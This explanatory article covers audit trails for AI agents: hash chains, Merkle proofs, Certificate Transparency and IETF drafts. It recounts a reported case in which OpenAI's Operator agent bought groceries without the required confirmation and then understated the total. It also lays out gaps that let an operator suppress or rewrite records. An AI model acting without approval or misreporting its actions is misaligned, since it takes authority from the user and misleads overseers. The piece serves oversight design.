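# Read-only audit access to an AI agent's provenance records, and how outsiders can verify them

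## What an agent's provenance chain contains and how a record is verified

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a payment service or an email account. The agent's provenance chain is the linked record of what the agent was, who gave it authority, what it read, what it did and what followed. Read-only audit access lets an identified outsider, such as a customer, a regulator or a hired auditor, retrieve and check that record but not change it. Checking it is difficult because the organisation that runs the agent, its operator, usually keeps the log as well and may have an interest in what the log contains.

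The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes a small disputed purchase that illustrates most of what such a record must contain. In February 2025 the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, then in preview, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a grocery site with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart, another delivery service, and while Fowler was away from his computer it bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 without asking him. A tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the order from a credit card app alert. Operator later reported the purchase in its own window, but gave the total as $19.68. OpenAI's rules for the product required confirmation before any purchase,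 and the company conceded that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards.

Fowler knew what he had requested and what his card had been charged, but not why Operator had bought the eggs. A provenance chain is meant to record the steps between the request and the charge.

### The links in the chain

The log of a run usually comes from the harness, the software that runs the model and calls its tools. An auditor of the egg order would want the following from the harness or another source.

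| Link | What an auditor looks for | In the egg order |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model, harness and tool definitions in force at the time | Operator, preview release |
| Instructions | The user's words and the operator's standing rules | A request to find cheap eggs; the remark about adding more; OpenAI's confirmation rule |
| Delegated authority | Who let the agent use which account, for what, until when | Fowler's grocery logins, which also opened his saved cards |
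| Data read | Pages, files and tool results that reached the model | Two sites' listings; a checkout screen that probably obscured some fees |
| Tool calls | Each action with its arguments | Browser actions, among them the one that placed the order |
| Approvals | Who approved which action, and when | None |
| Effects | What changed, preferably as the affected system recorded it | A $31.43 charge and a delivery |
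| Hand-offs | Tasks and authority that passed to other agents | None in Fowler's account |

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, separates the provenance of the agent itself (its model, training data and deployer) from the provenance of what the agent produces or does. An auditor needs both, because a recorded click is evidence about the model version that made it, and a different version is a different product.

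Tool calls look like the easy row, since the harness has to issue each one anyway. Yet many logs keep the name of a call and drop its contents. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the case of an agent that queries a database: the log has an entry for the call but neither the query nor the data that came back, so an auditor can establish that something happened and not what. A proposed Internet standard has a similar hole. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), list seven things that audit events must record:

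- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision on it
- a time and an identifier that ties related events together
- any risk assessment behind the decision
- any later revocation and its cause

An IETF working group replaced the draft with its own version in September 2026. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the seven fields in the new version still omit the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log of the egg order could include all seven fields and show a permitted purchase on Instacart without giving the price.

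A provenance record also needs the context of each action. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log holds only the final email, nobody can distinguish this history from a clean first try or an attempt to get round the policy. Similarly, Fowler's remark about adding eggs might pass for permission to fill a basket and pay, unless the record also shows the earlier request to *find* cheap eggs and the $20 minimum. In that context, it reads as a way to see a price.

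The chain breaks most easily at hand-offs. If agent A gives a task to agent B, and B calls an outside service, a log that records only B's call makes the wrong party look responsible. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another IETF draft, proposes a separate record for each transfer of authority, showing who gave it, who received it, which operations it covers and when it expires. Later actors may add themselves to the chain but may not remove or reorder the names already there. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the links between records as the most resource-intensive part of a log to write and search at scale.

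### Reading without writing, during a run and after it

Commercial products already offer a form of read-only access. Redpanda, whose platform runs agents for companies, has a separate permission for viewing the audit log, which an employee can hold without being an administrator. Its documentation warns that the events may include user identities and captured request data. This kind of permission prevents readers from changing the log, but an operator who can edit the underlying database could still show them altered records. An interface for outsiders therefore also needs material against which readers can check the records it returns. The operator and the reader must also authenticate to each other, because the operator has to know who is reading the private contents and the reader has to know whose records they are.

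Zhao sorts the records a reader might see by when they exist: a declared configuration before the run, the steps taken so far during it, and the finished record afterwards. A reader needs a record of the run to learn what the agent did, because the configuration can show only what it was able to do.

Queries during a run are narrow and urgent, such as whether the agent has placed an order in the last minute or whose authority it is acting under now. Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe a procurement agent that manages orders and stock for days or weeks while its permissions change. An audit at the end of such a run comes too late to be of much use. But the record is unfinished during the run, so an approval that seems to be missing may appear a second later. Read access also doesn't let an auditor stop the agent. With a live view, Fowler might have noticed the full basket, but he would have needed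 some other control to prevent the sale.

In a full audit afterwards, auditors have time to read everything, including records that contradict the operator's account. But years later, the operator may have retired the model, replaced its signing keys and lost the staff who understood the log format. The evidence that the records are genuine therefore has to be preserved with them.

### Who needs to see what

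The operator needs nearly the whole record to run and repair the agent. A user needs much less, but needs a readable account of what the agent did in the user's name, with which accounts and at what cost. The counterparty, here Instacart, has reason to ask whether an order came from an agent and whether the agent had valid authority, but it has no claim to the conversation in which the customer explained what he wanted. It also keeps its own records, which turn out to be very important. A regulator may want the same few fields across thousands of runs, plus assurance that nobody deletes them early. The public often needs only evidence that a log exists and that nobody has rewritten it, and reports of what went wrong. For the egg order, the public got a newspaper column and an entry on the AI Incident Database's *Operator* page, which dates the incident to 7 February 2025.

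An independent auditor needs the widest view of the records, and its independence should also be checked. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading that independence on three scales: whom the auditor works for, whether it relies on the same family of AI model as the agent under audit, and where its evidence comes from. On the third, the paper states that "an audit built on self-reported logs is a narrative, not evidence." That goes a little far, since a self-reported log can still be evidence against the party that wrote it. But such a log is weak support for the operator's own claims, because it is self-reported.

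The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents that sets out ten principles. One of them, auditability, requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during and after execution. The report makes agent developers responsible for building the logging, which should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of reasoning, such as plans the agent rejected. Developers should also add an interface through which users can inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers, the organisations that put the agent to use, should adapt the logging to their setting, protect it against tampering and monitor it for incidents. Where several agents work together across organisations, the operator of the layer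 that coordinates them must keep the audit trails coherent.

This division works best when the developer and deployer are different firms that can hold each other to it. OpenAI both built and ran Operator, so both sets of duties would have fallen to the company whose safeguard had failed. The practical guidance under the principle also assigns no duties to auditors, counterparties or regulators, and doesn't define who counts as an authorised party. An outsider who gains access still relies on records supplied by the agent's operator, though cryptography can remove part of that dependence.

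### Hashes, signatures and hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who keeps only the hash of a record can therefore check later whether the operator has handed over that same record. Both sides must first agree on an exact encoding, because two programs may write the same record with its fields in a different order and so compute different hashes.

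To create a digital signature, software combines the record with a private key that the signer keeps secret. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature against the record. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. By itself, it doesn't show when they signed or whether the contents are accurate. An operator that holds the key can also sign a different version later, and both signatures will be valid.

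Hashes can protect the order of records as well as their contents. Suppose that Operator's harness had logged the egg order in eight entries (an invented log, built on Fowler's account):

1. Fowler's request and address
2. his sign-in to the grocery services
3. the Mercato listing and its minimum order
4. his remark about adding eggs
5. the Instacart listing
6. the contents of the basket
7. the submission of the order
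8. Operator's report of a $19.68 total

In a hash chain each entry carries the hash of the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that decides on agents' tool calls from a separate machine, computes the chain this way:

```
hash 7 = SHA-256( hash 6, sequence number 7, contents of entry 7 )
```

To verify the log, a program starts from a fixed initial value, recomputes every hash, and reports the first break. The break may be a gap in the numbering, a wrong predecessor hash, or an entry whose contents no longer match its own hash.

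If someone with access to the log inserts a false confirmation by Fowler into entry 6, the entry no longer matches its hash. The forger can recompute the hash, but entry 7 still contains the old value, so the forger must also redo entry 7 and every entry after it. A computer can do this easily. The chain therefore exposes a careless edit, or an edit by someone who can reach only part of the log. If the operator can rewrite the whole log, the chain helps only if a copy of the latest hash has already been stored elsewhere. A dated copy of that hash, together with the log's length, is called a checkpoint, and an outside party that stores or countersigns checkpoints is called a witness. The witness doesn't need to see any entries. Once it holds hash 8, the operator could alter those eight entries undetected only by finding a different log that ends in the same 32 bytes, which nobody knows how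 to do.

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of agent records on four levels: no protection, append-only storage, hash-chained, and signed. They hold that signatures let a third party verify a record without relying on the original system. That claim seems too strong when the operator holds the signing key. Zhao, a co-author, later wrote explicitly that a signed and hash-chained log can pass verification even after being rewritten if nobody outside has a checkpoint. Delay is a poor reason to skip the protection. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before execution and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any such protection for their records.

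### Merkle trees and the inclusion proof

A chain is clumsy for an outsider who wants to check one record. To connect entry 7 to the latest hash, the outsider must recompute every later link, and for an early entry in a log of a million that means nearly a million steps. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that a handful will do. The log software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value remains, the root:

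```
                        root
                /                  \
           H1-4                      H5-8
          /    \                    /    \
      H1-2      H3-4            H5-6      H7-8
      /  \      /  \            /  \      /  \
    H1   H2   H3   H4         H5   H6   H7   H8
```

Say that Instacart, or an auditor working for Fowler, wants to confirm that entry 7, the submission of the order, belongs to the log whose root a witness stored on the day. The operator sends entry 7, its position in the log, and three hashes: H8, H5-6 and H1-4. These three are the inclusion proof. The auditor then works upwards:

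```
H7    = hash( entry 7 )
H7-8  = hash( H7,   H8   )
H5-8  = hash( H5-6, H7-8 )
root  = hash( H1-4, H5-8 )
```

If the last line equals the witness's root, entry 7 was in the log with exactly these contents when the witness received that root. If the operator had changed the entry since then, H7 and every value above it would differ, and the operator would have no set of three hashes that produced the witness's root.

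Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 1,048,576 records, so a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A billion records would need 30 hashes. The same tree supports consistency proofs, which show that a later log only adds to an earlier one. This helps expose an operator that shows different logs to different readers.

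The auditor in this example has seen one of eight entries. The other seven appear only inside hashes, which suits records that contain private messages and card details. But someone who knows everything about an entry except a price below $100 can find the price by hashing all ten thousand possibilities and checking which one matches. Systems that share hashes of private records can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each record before hashing it.

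An inclusion proof also can't show that an entry is absent, only that one is present. Fowler's complaint was about an entry that should have existed but didn't, his approval. A tree that stores records chronologically offers no short proof of absence, so the auditor has to open all eight entries to establish that the log holds no approval.

### What "verified" can mean

After running these checks, software may print only the word "verified", which readers can take as the answer to any of four questions.

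A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was written. Hashes, signatures and checkpoints verify this well, but they can't detect changes the operator made before a checkpoint reached a witness.

**Is it complete?** A log is complete if it has an entry for every relevant event. If the log of the egg order contains no approval, either Operator never asked or the harness failed to record the answer. Nian and colleagues treat this ambiguity as an open problem and suggest that a log may need explicit marks for the start and end of each phase. Another remedy is a second writer, a party or component that keeps its own record of the same events and that the agent and its harness do not control. Fowler's card company happened to serve as one, because its alert to him did not depend on Operator reporting the purchase.

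A record is true if the event happened as described. Zhao borrows part of this from financial auditing, which tests separately for "occurrence" (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event has a record). An intact record can still be false. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of the omissions and fabrications that the researchers had injected. Similarly, Operator's report of $19.68 was $11.75 too low, but if OpenAI had signed it and sent its hash to a witness within a second, the report would still verify today.

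Whether an action was authorised depends on whose rule applies, and the record of what happened does not determine that. Instacart received the egg order from a signed-in customer with a saved card and had no evident reason to refuse it. The order broke OpenAI's own rule because it lacked a confirmation. Even a confirmation might not have been enough. Kasselman and colleagues hold that a click in the agent's own window is not authorisation by itself, and that software must bind it to a grant from a separate authorisation server, the system that issues permissions. Two auditors could therefore work from the same complete and accurate record and disagree about whether anyone had authorised the order. Zhao would have them name the policy and its version before opening the log.

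## Certificate Transparency: a log that anyone can read and check

An operator that wants outsiders to check its log needs a server that answers their requests for records and proofs. Certificate Transparency, the public log system for website certificates, has worked this way for more than ten years, and its readers have caught both bad certificates and faulty logs.

When a browser connects to a website, the server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a public key. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the file, and should first check that the applicant controls the name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted authorities, and in general any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any site, so one bad authority puts everyone at risk. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue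 hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes that break-in as the event that led to Certificate Transparency, before which bad certificates usually went unnoticed.

The remedy was to publish every certificate. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), usually called RFC 6962, sets out the design. Anyone may submit a certificate to a log, but to keep out spam, the certificate must lead back to an authority the log recognises. The log's server immediately returns a signed receipt that commits the log to adding the certificate to its Merkle tree within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The website then sends browsers the receipt along with the certificate. RFC 6962 forbids log operators from imposing any conditions on reading or sharing the data.

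### The read requests

RFC 6962 gives readers four main requests, none of which can change the log.

`get-sth` returns the latest signed tree head, which contains the number of records in the tree, the root hash, the time and the log's signature. The tree head is a checkpoint, and the signature stops the operator from disowning it later. By itself, it shows what the operator has committed to but not what the records contain.

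`get-sth-consistency` takes two tree sizes and returns a consistency proof. A reader can use the proof to check that the larger tree still holds every record of the smaller one, unchanged and in the same order.

`get-proof-by-hash` takes the hash of one record and returns its position and an inclusion proof. Once the time limit has passed, someone who has a certificate and its receipt can use this request to check whether the operator added the certificate to the log as promised. If no valid proof comes back, the signed receipt is evidence against the log. The request also reveals to the operator which certificate the person has seen, and so probably which site they visited. To protect privacy, Laurie and colleagues suggest asking through a trusted auditor or asking about a batch of neighbouring certificates at once. An investigator querying an agent's log would face a similar problem, since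 the query can reveal to the operator which action is under suspicion.

`get-entries` returns all the records between two positions, and is the only one of the four requests that shows what is in the log. The response is unsigned and doesn't need a signature, because a reader with all the records can rebuild the tree and compare its root with the signed one.

### A consistency proof from three records to seven

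Suppose that a reader stored the tree head when the log had three records and comes back when it has seven. This is the example in RFC 6962, relabelled here to match the earlier tree:

```
 3 records                     7 records

  old root                      new root
  /     \                    /           \
H1-2     H3              H1-4             H5-7
/  \                    /    \           /    \
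H1  H2              H1-2      H3-4    H5-6     H7
                    /  \      /  \    /  \
                   H1  H2    H3  H4  H5  H6
```

The server sends four hashes: H3, H4, H1-2 and H5-7. The reader uses two of them to rebuild the old root and all four to rebuild the new one:

```
old root = hash( H1-2, H3 )

H3-4     = hash( H3,   H4 )
H1-4     = hash( H1-2, H3-4 )
new root = hash( H1-4, H5-7 )
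```

Both results must match the signed tree heads. The proof works because both calculations use H1-2 and H3. The old root fixes their values, and the remaining lines show the same values in their proper places under the new root. If the operator had changed record 2 in the meantime, it would need one value of H1-2 to produce the old root and another to produce the new one, but it can send only one. H4 and H5-7 cover the four new records. The proof commits the operator to those records but doesn't show whether they are correct.

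(The code leaves out one detail. The log software puts a 0 byte in front of a record before hashing it and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.)

A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the larger tree has levels. For a log of 65 million certificates, the maximum is 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

### Monitors and auditors

Laurie and colleagues expected two kinds of reader. A monitor downloads every record in the logs it watches, rebuilds the trees and looks for certificates that shouldn't exist. An auditor works from fragments, such as a receipt or a pair of tree heads, and checks that they are consistent. Auditing takes so little work that a browser can include an auditor. Full monitoring takes much more. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* reports that SSLMate, which sells monitoring, keeps a 51-terabyte database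 of every log's contents.

An auditor can verify that a log behaves properly without knowing whether any certificate in it is legitimate. A monitor needs to read the log's contents and know which certificates a site actually ordered. Often only the site's owner knows that, so monitoring services send alerts to owners and let them judge whether the certificates are legitimate.

Wrongly issued certificates can go unnoticed even when the log works correctly. Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into network addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said that they were internal tests and that somebody had entered the wrong address. The certificates appeared in public logs but drew public attention only in September 2025,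 through a post on Hacker News and then mailing-list reports such as Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*. Cloudflare sells a service that monitors logs for such certificates, but its own system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and its staff misjudged two private reports before they noticed a public one. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

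### Faulty logs and split views

Monitors also catch faults in the logs themselves. On 30 June 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter rebuilt the tree of Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert, and got a different root from the one the log had signed for 65,569,149 records. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the mismatch to record 65,562,066. He flipped each bit of that record's hash in turn until the result fitted the tree, and found that a single bit had changed, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) reported that Google's monitoring had also detected the fault.

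DigiCert couldn't repair the log without either finding a record that hashed to the wrong value, which is infeasible, or signing a second root for the same number of records, which is what a dishonest operator would do. Browsers retired the log, but websites were unaffected because browsers already required receipts from more than one log and kept counting those that Yeti 2022 had issued before it failed.

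In a split view, a log operator keeps two trees and shows a victim one that contains a fraudulent certificate and the monitors another without it. Rebuilding either tree wouldn't expose the fraud, because every proof within each tree would verify. To detect it, the two readers have to compare tree heads. If the heads have the same size and different roots, the operator's signatures on them prove the misconduct. If the sizes differ, the readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator won't be able to produce.

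The known cases of logs presenting conflicting trees look like accidents. In May 2016 Chrome's team found that the Izenpe log had presented two, because its operator had used the same signing key for a test log. The team disqualified it anyway, as Sleevi announced in *Upcoming CT Log Removal* (2016). Ayer had argued in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key* (2016) that the explanation shouldn't count, because if operators could attribute an awkward tree head to some other log, no pair of heads would ever prove anything. This seems harsh but right, since an outsider can't tell whether the excuse is honest. The next year Ayer found conflicting heads from a log run by Venafi. In *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017), he added that he could tell from his own record of the log that the certificate at position 90160 had changed.

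RFC 6962 relied on readers to exchange tree heads with each other, a process it called gossip, but left the method to a later document. With witnesses, readers don't have to find each other. A witness countersigns a tree head only after checking that it extends the last one it signed, and a reader who requires that countersignature can be fooled only if the witness fails or colludes. The IETF's draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) builds a similar check into the certificate. Each authority would keep a log of everything it issues, and a certificate would consist of an inclusion proof, the authority's signature and the signatures of outside parties that had checked the log.

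### From a database to static files

Serving all these readers became expensive. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority that also runs logs, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, put the annual cloud costs of its logs at close to seven figures. Readers who tried to copy a whole log overloaded the database behind it. Limiting their requests protected the database but slowed the monitors that the log was meant to serve.

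In 2023 the engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed publishing the tree as ordinary files instead. Each file, called a tile, holds 256 hashes or 256 certificates. A full tile never changes, so web caches can store copies of it, and readers can assemble proofs from tiles instead of asking a server to compute them. Let's Encrypt's static logs add a certificate to the tree before returning the receipt, which includes the certificate's position, so the 24-hour promise is no longer needed. Chrome allows static logs at most one minute to add a certificate.

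Running Tuscolo, a static log, costs about $10,000 a year, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*. MerkleMap, a monitoring service that refuses to support the new interface, estimates in *Static Certificate Transparency* that the old kind of database should cost Let's Encrypt at most $200,000 a year in Amazon's cloud, and under $20,000 on dedicated hardware. If the estimate for dedicated hardware is right, most of the saving came from leaving the cloud. But cost was only part of the case for static logs. In a discussion that Valsorda (2026) began with *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, John Schanck reported that Mozilla's system for tracking revoked certificates follows static logs much more easily than the older ones, several of which it struggles to keep up with.

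Both interfaces remain in use. Chrome began to accept static logs in March 2025, provided each certificate also had a receipt from an RFC 6962 log (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). Chrome has since dropped this condition, but Apple still had it in April 2026. Let's Encrypt has closed its old logs and has preferred static ones for its own certificates since March 2026. According to Valsorda's figures from early April, the other large authorities still relied mostly on logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo.

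Static files also make a log easier to read after its operator has lost interest. Valsorda built a tool that packages old logs as tiles for the Internet Archive, and Google announced in January 2026 that it would switch off its own copies (Boneff, 2026, *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*). A reader with an old signed tree head can check the archived files against it without the original operator's help. Agent records that must outlast a product or a company could use the same arrangement.

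### Where agents differ from certificates

An agent's operator could answer the same four requests over a log of agent actions, using the same mathematics. But an entry in a certificate log contains the certificate itself, so anyone can examine its signature, even though the authority may have been wrong to issue it. An entry in an agent's log only describes an event that happened elsewhere, and the description can be wrong, as Operator's report of the total was.

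Browsers also give certificate authorities a strong reason to use the logs. Chrome rejects a publicly trusted certificate unless it comes with receipts from at least two logs, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days, and at least two different log operators must be represented. Certificates from an authority that skips the logs therefore don't work in Chrome. Nothing similar stops an unlogged agent action. Instacart filled the egg order without asking for a log receipt, and an email from an agent arrives whether or not the harness has recorded it. A shop could refuse agents' orders that lack a receipt, as Chrome does with certificates. That wouldn't help when an agent reads a private file, because the only system that could refuse may belong to the agent's operator.

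Most programs that connect to services like 1.1.1.1 don't require log receipts, so Fina could have left its certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked wherever a program trusted Fina. That is why Cloudflare called the detection lucky. According to DigiCert, Google has since tightened its rules, giving authorities until 15 June 2026 to start logging every website certificate, including those not meant for browsers. But Chrome didn't trust Fina by default, so such a rule probably wouldn't have applied to it.

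Certificates are also public, while an agent's records are often private. An operator could publish signed tree heads and consistency proofs while keeping the records closed. Anyone could then act as an auditor and confirm that the log had only grown, but only people with access to the records could act as monitors and notice a purchase that nobody had approved. Outsiders found Fina's certificates after the most affected company's own monitoring had failed. With a closed agent log, no outsiders can do this, so a mistake by the few people with access is much more likely to go uncorrected.

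## The IETF drafts for signed records of agent actions

Even when the public can't read an agent's log, the operator can give its records to an outside party that stores them and vouches for their order. Several IETF drafts from 2026 would standardise this. Most of the drafts below build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which extends Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind. The IETF published SCITT's design in June 2026 as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). In its examples, which come from software, a supplier signs a list of a program's components, a tester signs a list of the program's flaws, and a buyer may need to establish years later what each signed.

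### How SCITT works

An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, the party that keeps the log. The service verifies the signature and applies its registration policy, a set of conditions for admission. If the statement passes, the service adds it to the log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the statement. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. Birkholz and colleagues call the readers relying parties, and an auditor is a relying party that replays the whole log.

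The service doesn't need to be able to read what it stores, because the issuer may encrypt a statement or submit only its hash. But it must register its admission policy in the log and give auditors enough information to repeat its checks, so that they can detect when it has admitted a statement it should have refused. An issuer can also register one statement with several services, so that readers don't have to depend on a single one.

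### One payment from capture to audit

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the SCITT architecture to agents. The operator is the issuer. An "evidence custodian" runs the transparency service. This is a separate organisation with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. The relying parties are auditors, regulators, insurers and counterparties.

Suppose that OpenAI had followed this profile when Operator bought the eggs. The order would have gone through six steps:

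1. OpenAI's capture software notices that Operator has placed an order and fills in a record of type `payment_initiation`, with the time, the agent's ID and version, and hashes of the agent's input and output.
2. The software removes Fowler's address from the record and puts a redaction receipt in its place.
3. It hashes the record, links it to the agent's previous one and signs it with a key that OpenAI has already registered with the custodian.
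4. The custodian checks the format, the signature, the link and the sequence number, and that OpenAI captured the record no more than 300 seconds before submitting it. If any check fails, the custodian must reject the record.
5. The custodian adds the record to the chain and returns a receipt, signed with its own key, that gives the record's ID, its position, its chain hash and the time of admission.
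6. Two years later, an auditor who has the record and the receipt verifies both without OpenAI's help.

The link in step 3 is a hash chain with two extra ingredients:

```
content hash = SHA-256( payload )

chain hash   = SHA-256( content hash  || previous chain hash ||
                        timestamp     || agent ID )
```

The bars mean that the software joins the values end to end. Each hash is 32 bytes, the timestamp is 8 bytes, and a 4-byte length precedes the agent ID, so any two programs compute the same result from the same values. For an agent's first record, the previous chain hash is 32 zero bytes.

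All these values are in a signed header outside the payload. A reader without permission to see the payload can still check which agent the record names, when the operator says the action took place, and where the record belongs in the chain. The header also lets such a reader count an agent's actions and see when it is busy, so Emirdag wants custodians to restrict access to headers as strictly as access to the records.

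### What the record contains

| | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent ID; model and framework versions; operator; signing key | ID of the running copy |
| Action | Type; outcome; hashes of input and output; tool calls | Readable summaries; hash of the agent's reasoning |
| Authority | Policies that applied | The person or firm the agent acted for; chain of delegation; access permissions; spending limits |
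| Time | When the action finished; when the software captured it | When the custodian admitted the record |
| Links | Session; reference numbers in outside systems | Parent record; wider workflow |

The lists of tool calls, policies and outside references are compulsory but may be empty.

The profile has no field for the amount of a payment. A valid record of the egg order could omit both the $31.43 and the shop's name, because the summary where OpenAI could put them is optional. If OpenAI left them out, the record would cover them only through hashes of the input and output, which an auditor can check once OpenAI hands over the originals. Emirdag wants evidence that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation. The profile lets them verify a record's integrity this way, but they may still need the operator's help to learn what the agent bought.

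Emirdag requires exactly one record for each "material" action. An action is material if it does at least one of the following:

- transfers money or financial instruments
- creates, changes or ends a legal obligation
- reads, changes or sends data that the law protects
- decides something that materially affects a person's rights or interests
- commits an outside system to a change that nobody can easily undo

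The draft also recommends treating any autonomous action with visible outside consequences as material. Even so, the submission of the order is the only one of the eight entries in the invented egg-order log that clearly qualifies. Fowler's remark about adding eggs, the two listings and the contents of the basket would not get separate records. An auditor could confirm that Operator had paid, but would have little evidence of what led it to pay. The optional field for spending limits might help, though OpenAI's software would fill that in too.

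Blocked actions also fit the profile poorly. The five outcomes it allows are completed, failed, partially completed, reversed and pending confirmation. In Nian and colleagues' example, a policy check stopped the agent's first email, and none of these outcomes clearly describes that. An operator could argue that an unsent email was not a material action at all.

The profile has three levels for identity and authority. A level 1 record names the agent and the operator, and its signature verifies with the registered key. Level 2 adds the permissions and expiry date of the access token the agent was using. Level 3 adds at least one credential from the chain of authority between the agent and the person or firm it acts for. Custodians must require level 1 and may require more for some kinds of action.

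Each higher level adds less assurance than it appears to. A level 2 record contains only the operator's description of a token, so the custodian can't check the token with its issuer. The egg order could probably have reached level 2, because Fowler had signed Operator in to his grocery accounts, but the record still wouldn't have shown whether he had approved the purchase.

### Redaction receipts

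A redaction receipt records which field the operator's software changed, when it changed it, which policy required the change, and the SHA-256 hash of the original value. If there is a later dispute about where the eggs went, Fowler can give the auditor his address. The auditor hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the receipt, so the custodian never has to hold the address.

Records of payments, credit decisions and protected data must have at least one redaction receipt, so it seems a payment record with nothing sensitive in it would fail registration. More seriously, the draft doesn't add a secret random value before hashing, so readers can guess short values. A payment card number usually has 16 digits. The first six identify the issuer, and shops often print the last four, so someone who knows those ten has at most a million numbers to try, which a computer can hash in about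 a second.

### Four checks, and two more

Emirdag's verification procedure has four steps:

1. Hash the payload and compare the result with the content hash in the header.
2. Recompute the chain hash from the four values in the header and compare it with the chain hash there.
3. Verify the signature with the operator's public key.
4. Confirm that the sequence number is one higher than the previous record's, or zero for the first record.

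A record that passes counts as verified. But if an operator rewrote and re-signed its whole chain, those records would pass too, so an auditor should also verify the custodian's signature on the receipt, which the operator can't forge, and check that the receipt contains the same chain hash. The procedure's second step takes the previous chain hash from the record being examined, so the auditor should also compare that value with the chain hash of the record before it. The custodian makes this comparison at registration, but the auditor should repeat it because an audit shouldn't rely on one party's word.

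These checks don't protect against a dishonest custodian. Emirdag concedes that an operator and a custodian acting together could invent, suppress or change records, and readers who have only that custodian's receipts would not detect it. Emirdag also claims that SCITT guarantees every reader the same version of the chain. Birkholz and colleagues require a log without forks, but they make consistency proofs optional, and a custodian that broke the rule could still show different chains to different readers until they compared receipts. It is also unclear who would pay the custodian. The operator is the most likely customer, and a custodian that depends on the operator's fees has some incentive to please it.

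### Why a missing record need not leave a gap

Emirdag lists suppression of evidence among the threats the profile addresses, and argues that a gap in the sequence numbers or an odd timestamp would reveal it even if an attacker controlled the capture software. This holds only if the suppressed record had already been given a sequence number.

Suppose an agent's latest record is number 40 and it then makes three payments, which should become records 41, 42 and 43. If someone deletes record 42 after the capture software has created it, the custodian rejects record 43, because its sequence number skips one and its previous chain hash matches nothing in the custodian's log. But if the capture software never records the second payment, the third payment becomes record 42, with a correct link to record 41. The custodian accepts it, and the auditor's checks all pass. The timestamps show only a normal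 pause between two payments.

Emirdag also relies on a hardware security module, a device that signs records without revealing the key. The module makes the key hard to steal, but it can't sign a record it never receives, and it may sign a false one. The operator can hide an action more easily by deciding that it wasn't material, or by running it under a second agent ID, which has a separate chain that the auditor may not know about. The operator can also leave out the latest action, since no later record exists to expose the gap. A rival draft, *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), presents registration as a defence against cutting off the end of a log, but registration can protect only the records that reach the service.

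Birkholz and colleagues are more cautious in RFC 9943. They warn that issuers can register some statements and withhold others, and they advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt. This works for a software buyer, who can refuse to install an unregistered program, but it is less useful for agents, because Emirdag's software creates the record after the action has finished, when the shop has already taken the money. Munoz (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, proposes registering the decision to allow, deny or challenge an action before the agent sends its request, with the record tied to the exact bytes of that request. A shop could then check for the record before taking the money.

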